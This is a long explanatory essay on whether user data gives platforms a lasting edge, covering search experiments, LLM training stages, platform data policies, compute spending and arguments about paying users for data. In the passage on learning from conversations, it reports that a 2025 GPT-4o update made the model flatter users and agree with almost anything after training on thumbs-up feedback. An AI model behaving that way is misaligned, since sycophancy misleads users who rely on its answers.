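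From this curve, the researchers estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. In their model of user choice, that improvement leaves Google's market share unchanged at 88.9% after rounding. Even if users paid attention and knew exactly how good both services were, sharing the data would change Google's share by only about 0.1 percentage points. The effect on market share also stays small when the researchers assume the strongest response to quality that their experiment allows.

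A proportional calculation gives a similar impression. Reversing Bing's results lowered the click-through rate by 15.3 points and Bing's share by perhaps 3.4 points. If the relation were linear, a 1.3-point improvement in click-through rate would raise Bing's share by about 0.3 points, or at most 0.8 if the reversal's true effect on share was 9 points. These estimates are for people who had already agreed to try Bing.

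Allcott and colleagues warn that their analysis of data "requires strong assumptions" and is more speculative than the rest of their findings. It uses only new queries, few of which ever become very popular, so the upper part of the curve is extrapolated. The main version ignores what Bing learns about one query from another, although they get similar numbers when they include this. The simulation also holds each firm's investment fixed. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model of tipping, the main benefit of sharing data comes from renewed investment over many years, which a one-off change in click-through rate would miss.

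The researchers have ties to both Google and Microsoft. Three of the five have worked at Microsoft Research. A fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, has done litigation consulting for Google and has belonged to a research network that Microsoft funds. Microsoft supplied the Bing data but had no right to review the paper, according to the researchers' summary for ProMarket, a site about competition policy. The paper does not appear to advocate for either company, since its finding on data sharing suits Google and its finding that people underrate Bing suits Microsoft.

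Earlier studies of search logs found effects of roughly the same size. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) also followed new queries, using logs from two large search engines. Going from 300 to 1,900 searches raised the click-through rate by about 2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 on the Bing curve. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) found an improvement of 3 to 5 points on Yahoo between the first search and the 5,000th, compared with 6.1 on the Bing curve.

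Schäfer and Sapi found that Yahoo learned more from each additional searcher when it already knew more about individual searchers. A firm that has many users and follows each of them for a long time may therefore have a larger advantage than its number of searches alone would give it. The Cliqz experiment could not measure this effect, because Cliqz did not personalise its results and the researchers compared them with unpersonalised results from Google and Bing.

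### Losing the market leader's suggestions

A third experiment, in China, involved many more people. For *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2026) worked with a technology company whose app had recently added search. The app suggests ways to complete a query as the user types. The company wrote some of these suggestions itself and bought others from China's leading search engine through an automated connection.

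For 108 days in 2021, the company cut off that connection for about half of 2.39 million users, chosen at random. The algorithm that ranked the suggestions stayed the same, and users could not tell where a suggestion came from. Those without the leader's suggestions had a click-through rate on suggestions 4.6% lower, in relative terms, than the others. They searched as much as before but pressed the ordinary search button 5.7% more often, presumably because the suggestions had become less useful.

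Lei and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions also lowers clicks on the top search result by 1.85%. By that ratio, losing the connection reduced clicks on the top result by a little under 1%.

The drop shrank over time, from between 8.1% and 9% in the first three weeks to between 3.6% and 4.5% in the last three or four. Lei and colleagues think the company's own suggestions got better because users were now clicking on those instead of the leader's. The company kept the data from the two halves of the experiment apart, so the system without the connection had to learn from its own users. The drop also shrank among people who had only just started using the search bar, which makes it unlikely that users were just getting used to worse suggestions. When someone typed a query they had typed before, most of the drop disappeared.

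If this explanation is right, a small firm that relies on the leader's suggestions collects fewer clicks on its own and improves more slowly. In a second experiment, which lasted one day, the company kept the leader's suggestions for some users but moved them down the list. Clicks fell by 3.6%, compared with 6.4% for users who lost the suggestions altogether. Lei and colleagues see this as a possible compromise, since the company would still benefit from the leader's suggestions while learning more for itself.

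However, the company bought finished suggestions without access to the searches behind them. It could not easily train its own algorithm on them, and contracts for such services may forbid it. A firm that received the leader's click-and-query data could train on that data and might learn faster. The slow recovery in this experiment is therefore weak evidence against sharing the underlying data.

### Why the results seem to disagree

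Most of the contrast between Cliqz and Bing comes from size. Suppose that over some period a small search engine receives a certain query 50 times, a medium-sized one 1,000 times and the leader 10,000 times. On Allcott and colleagues' curve, increasing to 10,000 searches would raise the click-through rate by about 4.2 percentage points for the small engine and about 2 for the medium-sized one. With a tenth of the leader's searches, the medium-sized engine already has about half of the benefit that the small one lacks. The curve also excludes empty results pages, which only the small engine is likely to produce.

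The Cliqz study itself supports this reading. On the rarest queries, raters scored Bing only 0.24 points below Google, but Cliqz a full point below. The ratings for Bing and Google alone would have led to the same conclusion that Allcott and colleagues reached, that Google's data were worth rather little to its main competitor.

The share of searches that are rare also depends on the size of the search engine, because a bigger one receives more repeat queries and so has little data on a smaller part of its traffic. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic in a week of searches that Cliqz recorded from a fairly small group of people. Over a year on Bing, 38.7% of searches were for queries made fewer than 100 times, or less than about twice a week. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since a query that appears once in a given week might be common in another.

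The Chinese experiment agrees with Cliqz at the level of single queries, since the loss was smaller for queries on which the company already had more searches of its own. Lei and colleagues also found that the loss came mainly from popular categories, which appears to conflict with Cliqz, but a category is much broader than a query. Entertainment may be popular while most individual searches about it are rare. The leader's suggestions also reflected what large numbers of people were searching for at that moment, which is most useful for popular topics that change quickly.

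The studies also measured different outcomes. Klein and colleagues measured whether people thought the results were good, Lei and colleagues measured whether people clicked, and Allcott and colleagues measured whether people would change search engine. Data can clearly improve quality without affecting market share, if people never try the improved service or don't care much about the difference. In a Dutch survey by Klein and colleagues, the three most common reasons people gave for using Google were that its results are high quality, that it is well known, and that it is the standard search engine on their device, and more data for rivals would affect only the first of these.

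Klein and colleagues conclude that sharing data is necessary for competition in search but not sufficient. Allcott and colleagues' results fit well with the claim that it is not sufficient. They fit less well with the claim that it is necessary, because in their model Bing could gain 15 percentage points from a change in defaults without any of Google's data. Data sharing seems more clearly necessary for a newcomer of Cliqz's size. If a search engine returns worse pages for most queries, letting more people try it may just lead them to avoid it.

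### Beyond search

The closest comparison outside search is forecasting at Amazon. According to Klein and colleagues, Patrick Bajari and co-authors found that Amazon's forecasts became more accurate as the data covered a longer period, with diminishing returns. The search logs show the same pattern. The finding also suggests that longer-established shops have an advantage that a new shop could not gain simply by attracting many customers at once.

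Lei and colleagues summarise several other experiments that removed personal data. When the Chinese retailer Alibaba stopped using personal data to recommend products to some of its shoppers, those shoppers engaged less with the site and bought less. When advertisers on Meta's platforms could no longer use data about what people did on other sites, they paid more to win each customer. In search, Hema Yoganarasimhan found substantial gains from using a person's own history to tailor the results. But Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found no change in how often people clicked when search engines such as Yahoo and Microsoft's cut the time they kept data about individuals to 90 days. Perhaps the older records had already lost most of their value, as old text about world news did for the language model that Valavi and colleagues trained.

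These experiments mostly concern learning from one person's data, while the Cliqz experiment and the Bing logs concern learning across users. A shop that recommends products relies on both kinds of learning. Google varies its search results by region but rarely by person, according to a German study that Klein and colleagues cite, so personal data probably matters more to such a shop than to search. The advertising result shows that data can also help by making adverts better targeted.

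The shape of the curve probably carries over from search to other services better than the numbers do. Most services have some equivalent of the rare query, such as an obscure song, a product that sells twice a year, or a country road at four in the morning. The share of use that such cases account for varies greatly between services and can't be inferred from figures for search. Social networks are a poor comparison with search, because people who stay for their friends would stay even if the recommendations were mediocre.

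None of the experiments ran long enough to show whether access to data brings new firms into a market. Lei and colleagues cite some evidence on this from gold mining. Abhishek Nagaraj found that mining companies with access to public satellite images from NASA's Landsat programme discovered more gold, and the gains were especially large for new entrants. But a search engine, unlike a mining company, has to persuade millions of people to change a habit before it can use what it has learned.

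## Does the argument hold for large language models?

Most of the measurements come from search engines, where a click improves the answer to one query. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, by contrast, learn in stages. Developers train them on an enormous amount of text, then tune them using answers and ratings from people, and often train them again on conversations with users. Owning a search engine or social network probably gives a developer only a modest advantage in the first two stages. Users' conversations may be more useful, but OpenAI and Anthropic collect those too, and neither started with a search engine or social network.

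### Pretraining on public text

During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage of text. It learns from its wrong guesses much as the spam filter does, but over trillions of tokens. The correct answer is the token that actually comes next, so nobody has to label anything or click on a result. Developers take most of the text from public web pages, books and code. Anyone can download a large part of the public web from Common Crawl, a free archive.

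*Data Focus and Control of Digital Infrastructures*, a draft paper on competition in AI, argues that platforms have an advantage mostly in tuning, which comes after a model's initial training. Newcomers can get crawled text, but it helps less with tuning, for which Google, Meta and Amazon have large stores of their own users' data. The draft gives no measurements of how much that data helps.

X had one of the world's largest collections of public conversation when its sister company xAI built the chatbot Grok. In July 2024, X's support page stated that xAI had not pretrained Grok on X data, according to the technology site Thurrott. xAI had used public text from the internet up to the third quarter of 2023, along with data reviewed by human tutors. By July 2024, X was using posts for later training. This shows that xAI could build a working chatbot without pretraining it on X posts, though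 the posts might still have been useful for pretraining.

A formula from 2022 gives a rough idea of what extra text is worth. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the loss is about 1.937. If a platform could add 10% more text from its own records, the loss would fall to 1.932. Ten times as much text would reduce it to 1.859.

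The formula treats all text as equally informative, and a platform's text may not be average. For a chatbot that has to answer questions about yesterday's election, ten million posts about it could be very useful, while ten million birthday greetings would add very little. The exact numbers also come from one family of models and one mixture of text. But returns diminish steeply enough that a platform would need either a huge amount of extra text or unusually useful text for its data to make much difference.

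### What platforms do with posts

Meta, LinkedIn and X now train language models on what their users post publicly, and users who object have to find the setting or form to opt out.

In Europe, Meta needed more than a year of talks with regulators before it began training its models on user content. In March 2024 it told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises many of the large technology companies for the EU, that it planned to use public content from adults on Facebook and Instagram. Meta paused the plan that June after the regulator raised concerns. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes Meta then made, including longer notice, a simpler objection form, and measures to filter the data and make people harder to identify. The regulator did not stop Meta from starting on 27 May 2025, but it asked for a report on how well the safeguards worked.

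Meta does not train its AI on private WhatsApp conversations, according to Fortune's *European users’ public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025). But the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explains that Meta planned to use all public posts, comments, photos, videos and captions by adults, including old ones. People who object later can stop future training on their data, but nobody can currently remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it.

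LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, was already training AI models on US users' data when it added users in Europe, the UK, Canada and Hong Kong. It had held back for nearly a year while it talked to regulators, according to Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Returns to Training AI Models on EU and UK Users’ Data* (2025). The setting that allows training was already on when a reporter with a US account checked it for Windows Latest's *LinkedIn AI training on personal data* (2025), and LinkedIn said it excluded private messages. The European terms cover people's profiles, activity, connections and group memberships, according to Open Terms Archive's *LinkedIn shares data with Microsoft and its subsidiaries to train AI models*. LinkedIn relies on "legitimate interest", a ground in European law that lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons are strong enough.

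X gives xAI public posts, profiles, engagement records and users' conversations with Grok for training. Users can turn this off in their settings or make their accounts private. However, the setting does not stop Grok from learning when it powers other parts of the service, such as recommendations.

Regulators have treated X less uniformly than Meta. In 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to court, and X promised never to train Grok on EU users' public posts, as Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts* reported. The commission dropped the case, but in April 2025 it opened an inquiry into the use of EU users' posts to train Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2025), which suggests the promise had not settled the matter. Switzerland's data protection authority, the FDPIC, concluded that X's opt-out satisfied Swiss law.

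A platform's most exclusive data is mostly private, and companies say they do not train AI on it. Google states in its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* that it does not use personal data in Google Photos to train generative models outside that product. In December 2026 the Irish regulator said it had "clear commitments" from several unnamed companies not to train AI on private emails and messages in Europe, according to Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI*. If companies keep these promises, counting every email in Gmail as part of Google's training advantage greatly overstates that advantage, at least in Europe.

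### Tuning with paid raters

A model that has only been through pretraining continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers fix this by tuning the model, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank several answers to the same prompt. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

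Training a model to follow instructions takes far less data than pretraining. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had about 40 contractors write and rank answers to tens of thousands of prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

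A company can hire 40 contractors without owning a social network. It may also need doctors or programmers to judge specialist answers, and they cost more, but any company with enough money can pay them. However, most of the prompts came from OpenAI's own customers, who had been trying out an earlier model. OpenAI learned from those prompts what people wanted to ask, which contractors can only guess, so having some users was already useful.

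Developers can also do without human judgement where a computer can check the result. For example, tests can check a program, and software can verify the answers to many mathematical problems. Developers can generate any amount of practice material for such tasks, and the main cost is running the model. Users' opinions matter more for things no program can check, such as whether an explanation was clear.

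### Learning from conversations

Chatbots collect conversational data that search engines never had much of. Users explain what they want, object to bad answers, paste in error messages, and eventually say thanks or give up. These conversations can show developers where a model fails and sometimes what it should have done.

The main providers train on these conversations unless users refuse. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* says that sharing is on by default for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, users who opt out can still release a whole conversation for training by giving one answer a thumbs up or down. OpenAI does not train on conversations from business customers or from programs that use its models unless the customer agrees.

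Google trains on Gemini conversations while a setting called Keep Activity is on. Its predecessor was on by default for adults in March 2025, according to Google. Under Google's current *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini can also collect information from connected apps and other services that people use with it, such as their Search or YouTube history. Human reviewers read some conversations, and Google keeps those for up to three years even if the user deletes them.

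Anthropic used to train on consumer conversations only if users agreed. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the new policy as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out, because training goes ahead unless users turn it off. Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they don't. *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, also from Anthropic, adds that turning the setting off does not affect models already trained, and that Anthropic may still use conversations flagged by its safety systems for safety research.

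Anthropic changed a policy its users presumably liked, which suggests it expected to gain from the data. OpenAI says that training on conversations improves ChatGPT. Neither company says on its policy page how much the data helps.

The code editor Cursor has published a rough measure of how much usage data can improve a model. Cursor predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer either accepts the suggestion or ignores it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes retraining the model frequently on these reactions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Cursor compared two versions of a product, so other changes may have contributed, but the gain is large. A young company achieved it with no special data except what came from its own product.

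Ordinary conversations are harder to learn from. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) identified users' reactions to answers in public collections of real chats. Training on what users said in these reactions improved models on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. The usefulness of this feedback also depended heavily on how well the user had written the first prompt.

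User feedback can even make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explains that a new training signal based on users' thumbs up and down sometimes favoured agreeable answers and, along with other changes, weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Search engines have a similar problem with clicks on sensational headlines. The problem may be worse for chatbots, since people often ask questions because they can't judge the answer.

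A clean experiment, similar to the one at Cliqz, would be for a developer to train the same model with all of its users' conversations, then with half, then with a tenth, and have people rate the answers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the data to do this and may well have done something similar internally. Outside researchers can work with public chats, but they cannot reproduce what a company learns from hundreds of millions of people.

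### Selling access and closing it

A developer that doesn't own a platform can sometimes buy data from one. Reddit, the best-known seller, told investors in early 2024, as it prepared to list on the stock market, that it had signed data licensing deals worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years. Its customers now include Google and OpenAI. Later that year, X adopted a policy that lets outside "collaborators" train on user data, which Morris (2024) thought could become a substantial source of revenue.

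Licences weaken the idea that only a platform's owner can use its data. Reddit can sell the same posts to several developers, and each can train on all of them. But Google can easily afford $203 million and most university laboratories cannot, so a market in licences mainly helps wealthy newcomers.

Platforms have also made their data harder to take for free. In August 2026 X sent legal letters to Nitter and XCancel, two services that let people read posts without visiting X, and both went offline. Masnick (2026), a board member of X's competitor Bluesky, argues in *X Kills Nitter And Xcancel, The Last Ways To Read Tweets* that this hurts journalists and researchers and breaks many archived links. X accused Nitter of scraping (automatically copying pages in bulk) and of getting around its access rules. Others could still run Nitter's open-source software, and at least one popular copy in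 Singapore stayed up at first, according to The Next Web's *Nitter is offline after seven years, shut down by cease-and-desist letters*.

LinkedIn sued two software companies for scraping, accusing them of creating millions of fake accounts to copy profiles, posts and comments. Smalley (2026) reported in *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data* that a judge finalised a settlement in September 2026 requiring the companies to stop scraping and delete the data. A LinkedIn executive welcomed the result by saying "Your profile is yours". Many users would presumably agree, and would also object to LinkedIn training models on their profiles by default.

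From 20 December 2026, LinkedIn will also remove contacts' email addresses, employers and job titles from the file that users can download. Names, profile links and connection dates will remain. LinkedIn says this protects the contacts' privacy, which is a fair point, since their addresses are their data too. Hutchinson (2026) notes in *LinkedIn implements restrictions on personal data access* that the file becomes far less useful for reaching people outside LinkedIn.

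From February 2027, Google will require AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to access Gmail, Google Drive and related services through its own servers. The announcement annoyed business customers and developers, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*. In *Whose Data Is It, Anyway?*, Battelle (2026) interprets these changes, and similar ones at Salesforce, Amazon and Apple, as companies restricting access to data so that they can charge for it later. Google says it wants to protect user data and prevent automated misuse, and both explanations could be true.

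These closures harm pretraining least, because AI developers already have years of old web pages, though they will miss what people write from now on. This loss matters more for fast-moving subjects, as the experiment with ageing Reddit text suggested. Grok can search public posts on X as they appear and use them in its answers, which gives it an advantage on breaking news even if it never trains on those posts. Rivals need X's permission to get the same access, whereas they can read open social networks as freely as the networks' operators can.

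### Computing power as the tighter limit

If platform data were decisive, the owners of the biggest platforms should have the best models. Google has one of the strongest, but so do OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta owns the largest social networks in the world and is not among the leaders. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind. Several come from young Chinese companies that had no large platform when they started.

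The open models are weaker evidence against the argument than they seem, because their developers can train them on a stronger model's answers (distillation) and so benefit indirectly from whatever that model learned from its users. Still, the speed at which rivals catch up matters, because an advantage they can copy in months entrenches a company less firmly than records they can never get.

The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues also suggests why data alone doesn't help much. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so training a model of the same size on ten times as much text takes ten times as much computing. A platform with a vast archive but too few chips therefore can't train on all of it.

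Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some unrelated items. It is nearly 15,000 times the value of the licences that Reddit announced in 2024.

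Prices don't show whether data or computing power matters more. Text is cheap partly because copying it costs almost nothing, and a cheap resource can still be essential, as water is. But prices do show that a newcomer will find computing power harder to afford than data. A few hundred million dollars would buy a great deal of text and pay many contractors, but it is a tiny fraction of what the largest companies spend on data centres.

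The draft paper on data and infrastructure treats computing power as the new part of an older concentration, and notes that it can help companies gather still more data. Four of the five big spenders own large platforms. OpenAI got much of its early money and computing power from Microsoft, and Anthropic has relied on Amazon and Google for both. The two companies needed the platforms' money, though not their data. Giving everyone access to user data would therefore do little to reduce this dependence. Training on scattered computers is a separate proposal with its own difficulties.

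### How chatbots could start a loop of their own

OpenAI and Anthropic did not need data from existing users to get started, but their next competitor may find it harder to do without. More than a billion people now talk to chatbots. If training on these conversations improves the models noticeably, a newcomer without them faces the same problem as a new search engine.

The feedback loop would probably be weaker for language models than for search. What a model learns from a conversation about a broken boiler can help it answer a question about a broken dishwasher, so it depends less on having seen each request before. A newcomer can therefore learn more from a small collection of conversations, and each extra conversation improves the leader's model less.

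Chatbots that store information about their users create another barrier. A person whose assistant has stored their job, their children's names and their preferred spreadsheet layout would have to give a rival assistant all this information again. As with the Nest thermostat, this discourages switching even if the underlying models are equally good. Google lowers the barrier for people moving to Gemini by letting them import conversations from other AI services.

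Existing platforms can also put their assistants in products people already use, an advantage that requires no training data. Google can put Gemini in Chrome, Maps, its messaging app and Android phones, where it reaches people who never chose a chatbot. X can put Grok beside every post. Just as some people in the Bing experiment never bothered to switch back, some will presumably use whichever assistant is already on the screen, and their conversations will go to the company that owns it.

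Control over personal data matters more with agents, because they are useful only if they can reach a person's mail, calendar and files. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) reviews the functions that Google's new Gmail server offered in late November. An outside agent could search, read and file messages and draft a reply, but sending the reply required a partnership with Google. If Gemini, Google's own assistant, could send mail and most others couldn't, many people would choose it for that reason, however good the other models were.

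## Who gains from user data, and could users be paid for it?

Most web platforms charge users nothing and pay them nothing for their data. Users appear to benefit from this exchange, since they value the services at much more than the platforms earn from them. But they also give up their data for too little, partly because each person's records help a platform learn about other people, who have no say in the exchange. Several economists and philosophers therefore want platforms to pay users for data. The payments would probably be small, and paying people individually would still let platforms learn about others who had not agreed to it.

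### What free services are worth to users

A buyer who would have paid $100 for a pair of shoes but gets them for $70 is $30 better off, a gain economists call consumer surplus. When a service is free, the surplus is its whole value to the user, but there is no price to help estimate it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, therefore asked people how much money they would accept to give up a service.

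Researchers offered each person in a representative sample of US Facebook users a single amount, between $1 and $1,000, to stay off Facebook for a month. To give people a reason to answer honestly, they acted on the choice of one in every 200 participants, and paid only after checking that the person had stayed off. The median user wanted $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, but the samples were too small to show that the value had fallen.

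At the 2017 monthly rate, a year of Facebook was worth about $450 to the median US user. Facebook's revenue that year was about $84 per user in the US and Canada, and about half of its worldwide revenue was operating profit. So the median user got roughly five times as much value from Facebook as the company took in per user, and more than ten times what it made in profit per user. These ratios are rough because they compare a median with an average and assume that a year without Facebook bothers people twelve times as much as a month without it. Still, the gap is too large for these problems to explain.

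Facebook may nonetheless have kept a larger share of the gains than most innovators do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that producers capture 2.2% of the gains from innovation on average. On the figures above, Facebook's profit is 8% or 9% of the combined benefit. Boing Boing's *Facebook is worth much less to its users than search and email* (2018) suggests a reason. Someone unhappy with an email provider can easily find another, but a Facebook user's friends are all on Facebook, so the only serious alternative is to give up social media.

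The researchers also asked a much larger US sample how much money they would want to give up whole categories of service for a year, but didn't carry out any of the choices. In 2017 the median answer was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for maps and $322 for social media. These figures deserve less trust. People apparently asked for less money to give up all social media than Facebook users did to give up Facebook, although the larger sample probably included many people who rarely used either.

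No search company earns close to $17,530 per user, but nearly all of that benefit comes from having some search engine rather than from any one company. If Google closed, people would use Bing. In the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the median Chrome user wanted $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, or about $83 a year.

### Why a large benefit does not settle the division

These experiments measure what services are worth, and services depend on engineers, computers and other people's web pages as well as user data. Nobody has measured how much of the $450 depends on Facebook's records of its users, so the figures cannot show who keeps most of the data's value.

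Some of the benefit also comes from other users. In a laboratory experiment with European students, the median participant wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, compared with €97 for Facebook. The students said they relied on WhatsApp to keep in touch with family, friends and colleagues. A student who left alone would lose all these contacts, but would lose much less if everyone moved to another app together. The amounts students asked for therefore include the value of reaching their contacts as well as the value of the app itself.

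Users can benefit greatly from a service and still get a poor deal. A farmer who would be ruined without the district's only mill gains enormously from it, but may still get a bad price for grain. To judge whether the split is fair, we need to know what each side contributed and what each could have got elsewhere. A service can also be valuable without profiting from data. In a 2017 presentation, Brynjolfsson put the median value of Wikipedia, which is written by volunteers, at $150 a year.

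Efficiency is separate from fairness. An exchange is inefficient if some other arrangement could make everyone better off, with compensation where necessary. When people say how much money they would accept to leave Facebook, they consider the effects on themselves and have no reason to count what their data reveals about relatives, neighbours and friends.

### Why one person's data sells cheaply

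In an experiment by Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker, a majority of the MIT students were willing to hand over the email addresses of three close friends for a free pizza. The friends lost some privacy through a trade they weren't part of. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality.

With platforms, the disclosure is usually less direct. If people who buy the same groceries tend to vote the same way, one shopper's records help predict another's vote. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models how this affects prices. It defines leaked information as the reduction in a platform's average squared error when it predicts something about a person. A person's leaked information can increase when other people share data, even if that person shares nothing.

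Suppose a platform wants to predict one trait, such as interest in gambling, for two people, Ana and Ben. Their traits have a correlation of 0.9, and each person's data reveals their own trait exactly. If Ben sells his data, the platform can also use it to predict Ana's trait. It learns 81% of the variance in her trait, which is the square of the correlation (0.9² = 0.81). If Ana values complete privacy at 100, she loses 81 from Ben's sale, and nobody pays her for it. She has only 19 left to protect, so she would then sell her own data for 19.

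In general, the lowest price a person will accept is

p = v × (I₁ − I₀),

where v is the value they place on complete privacy, I₁ is the fraction of the variance the platform learns about them if they sell, and I₀ is the fraction it learns anyway.

Suppose Ben values his privacy at only 20, and complete knowledge of either person is worth 50 to the platform. If their traits were unrelated, the platform would buy Ben's data but not Ana's, which is the best outcome overall. But with a correlation of 0.9, it can buy from both. Ana accepts 19 and Ben accepts 3.8, each because the other is selling. The platform pays 22.8 for information worth 100 to it, while Ana and Ben lose privacy they value at 120.

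If Ana and Ben each expected the other to refuse these offers, neither would have a reason to accept, so both refusing is a stable outcome. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when there are several stable outcomes, the platform gets the one it prefers. That seems reasonable for a firm dealing with millions of strangers who cannot coordinate.

The sale can be efficient. If Ana valued her privacy at 40, the platform would value the information more than either person valued keeping it private, and the correlation would only shift money to the platform. Serious waste occurs when people who care little about privacy expose people who care a lot. Acemoglu and colleagues find conditions under which closing the data market altogether would leave people better off.

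They also suggest two gentler remedies. One is a tax on each sale of data, set to match the harm that the seller's data does to others. This would lead to the best outcome, but no government could calculate the tax for everyone. Alternatively, an intermediary might remove from each person's data whatever helps predict other people. In the example, the platform could then explain 19% of the variance in Ben's trait and none in Ana's. The intermediary would need Ana's data to do this, so she would have to trust it.

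Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, add a market for goods. In their model, an intermediary buys information from consumers about how much they want a product and sells it to the producer, who uses it to set prices. The intermediary also shares the information with other consumers, who may learn something about their own tastes. Sharing can help people, as when drivers learn of a traffic jam from another driver's location. Sharing does most harm when consumers have similar tastes and already know them well, because they then learn little from each other while the producer learns how much it can charge.

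The intermediary has to compensate each person only for how their own disclosure affects them. When many people have similar tastes, one more person's data adds almost nothing to what the producer already knows, so refusing to sell would barely protect that person. As the number of consumers grows, payments shrink and the intermediary ends up with the whole value of the information.

This partly explains the "privacy paradox", in which people say they value privacy but give up data for very little. They may accept a low price because refusing would protect them little, even if they care about privacy. Bergemann and colleagues also find that the same mechanism gives consumers some protection. If consumers are alike, the intermediary earns more by selling anonymous information about the whole market than by enabling the producer to charge each person a different price. This keeps identities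 private, but the producer can still raise the price for everyone.

More competition between platforms does not necessarily help. Ben can expose Ana to any platform he joins, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition may make things worse. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models platforms that serve a user and sell that person's data to an advertiser. Adding platforms raises total welfare, but the advertiser benefits and the user may not. Banning such sales is best for users only if every platform could cover its costs without that income. Otherwise some platforms would close, and users do better if the law requires platforms to make the data less precise before selling it.

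### Should data count as labour?

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argue that data is at least partly the work of users, who should be able to demand pay for it, and that companies are wrong to treat it as capital they create by observing willing people. They blame the low price of data on monopsony, the position of a buyer with few or no competitors, and call for competition, regulation and a "data labor movement" to oppose it.

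Part of their case, made in an article for Brookings, is that people work harder and produce better things when they have an incentive, and that unpaid users have no reason to provide good data, which limits what AI can achieve. This is plausible for tasks such as correcting a translation or explaining why a chatbot's answer was wrong, but less so for clicks, since people paid a cent per click would soon click on pages they didn't want to see.

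*The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) defines data labour as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". This includes labelling images for wages, drawing a picture that a company later uses to train an image generator, and solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. People often don't know they are doing it. The paper sorts these activities by criteria including whether people know that a company is capturing their data, how easily the company could replace them, and whether the resulting technology threatens their jobs. By these criteria, an illustrator whose work trains an image generator has a stronger claim to payment than someone who scrolls past an advert.

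Jonker (2025), in *Is Data Labor?* (Business Ethics Quarterly), gives two answers to whether users who generate data are working. In the everyday sense, work is important, effortful activity that takes priority over other activities and deserves thanks and pay. A professional video game player practising a move can reasonably say they are too busy to come to dinner, but someone making the same move to relax cannot. Using a search engine mostly does not count as work in this sense. A professor who looks up an article is working for the university, but few people would say that she is also working for Google.

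However, Jonker thinks labour law exists because workers are usually in a weak bargaining position. Nearly everyone needs a wage, most employers can manage without any one worker, and a contract leaves the employer free to decide much of what the worker will do. Platform users are in a similar position. It is hard to live without platforms, losing one user makes little difference to a platform, and the terms of service usually let the platform find new uses for their data later. Jonker concludes that users should have something like the protections of labour law, including the right to organise, whether or not their clicks count as work in the everyday sense.

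This seems the stronger argument, and the example of Ana and Ben supports it. A union representing both would ask for at least 120, which is more than the platform would pay, so the harmful sale would not happen. If Ana valued her privacy at 40, the union would ask for at least 60 and might get as much as 100, whereas Ana and Ben, selling separately, would accept a total of 11.4. The union gets a better result because it considers how each member's sale affects the other. It would not help a non-member with similar traits.

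Tae Wan Kim and a co-author have more recently argued that users are workers. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Kim teaches business ethics, they ask whether people are "merely horses leaving digital manure behind". Manure can be valuable too, so the value of user data does not show that users were working when they produced it. The case for payment therefore has to rest on bargaining power or on what people are owed for other reasons.

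### How ownership changes the use of data

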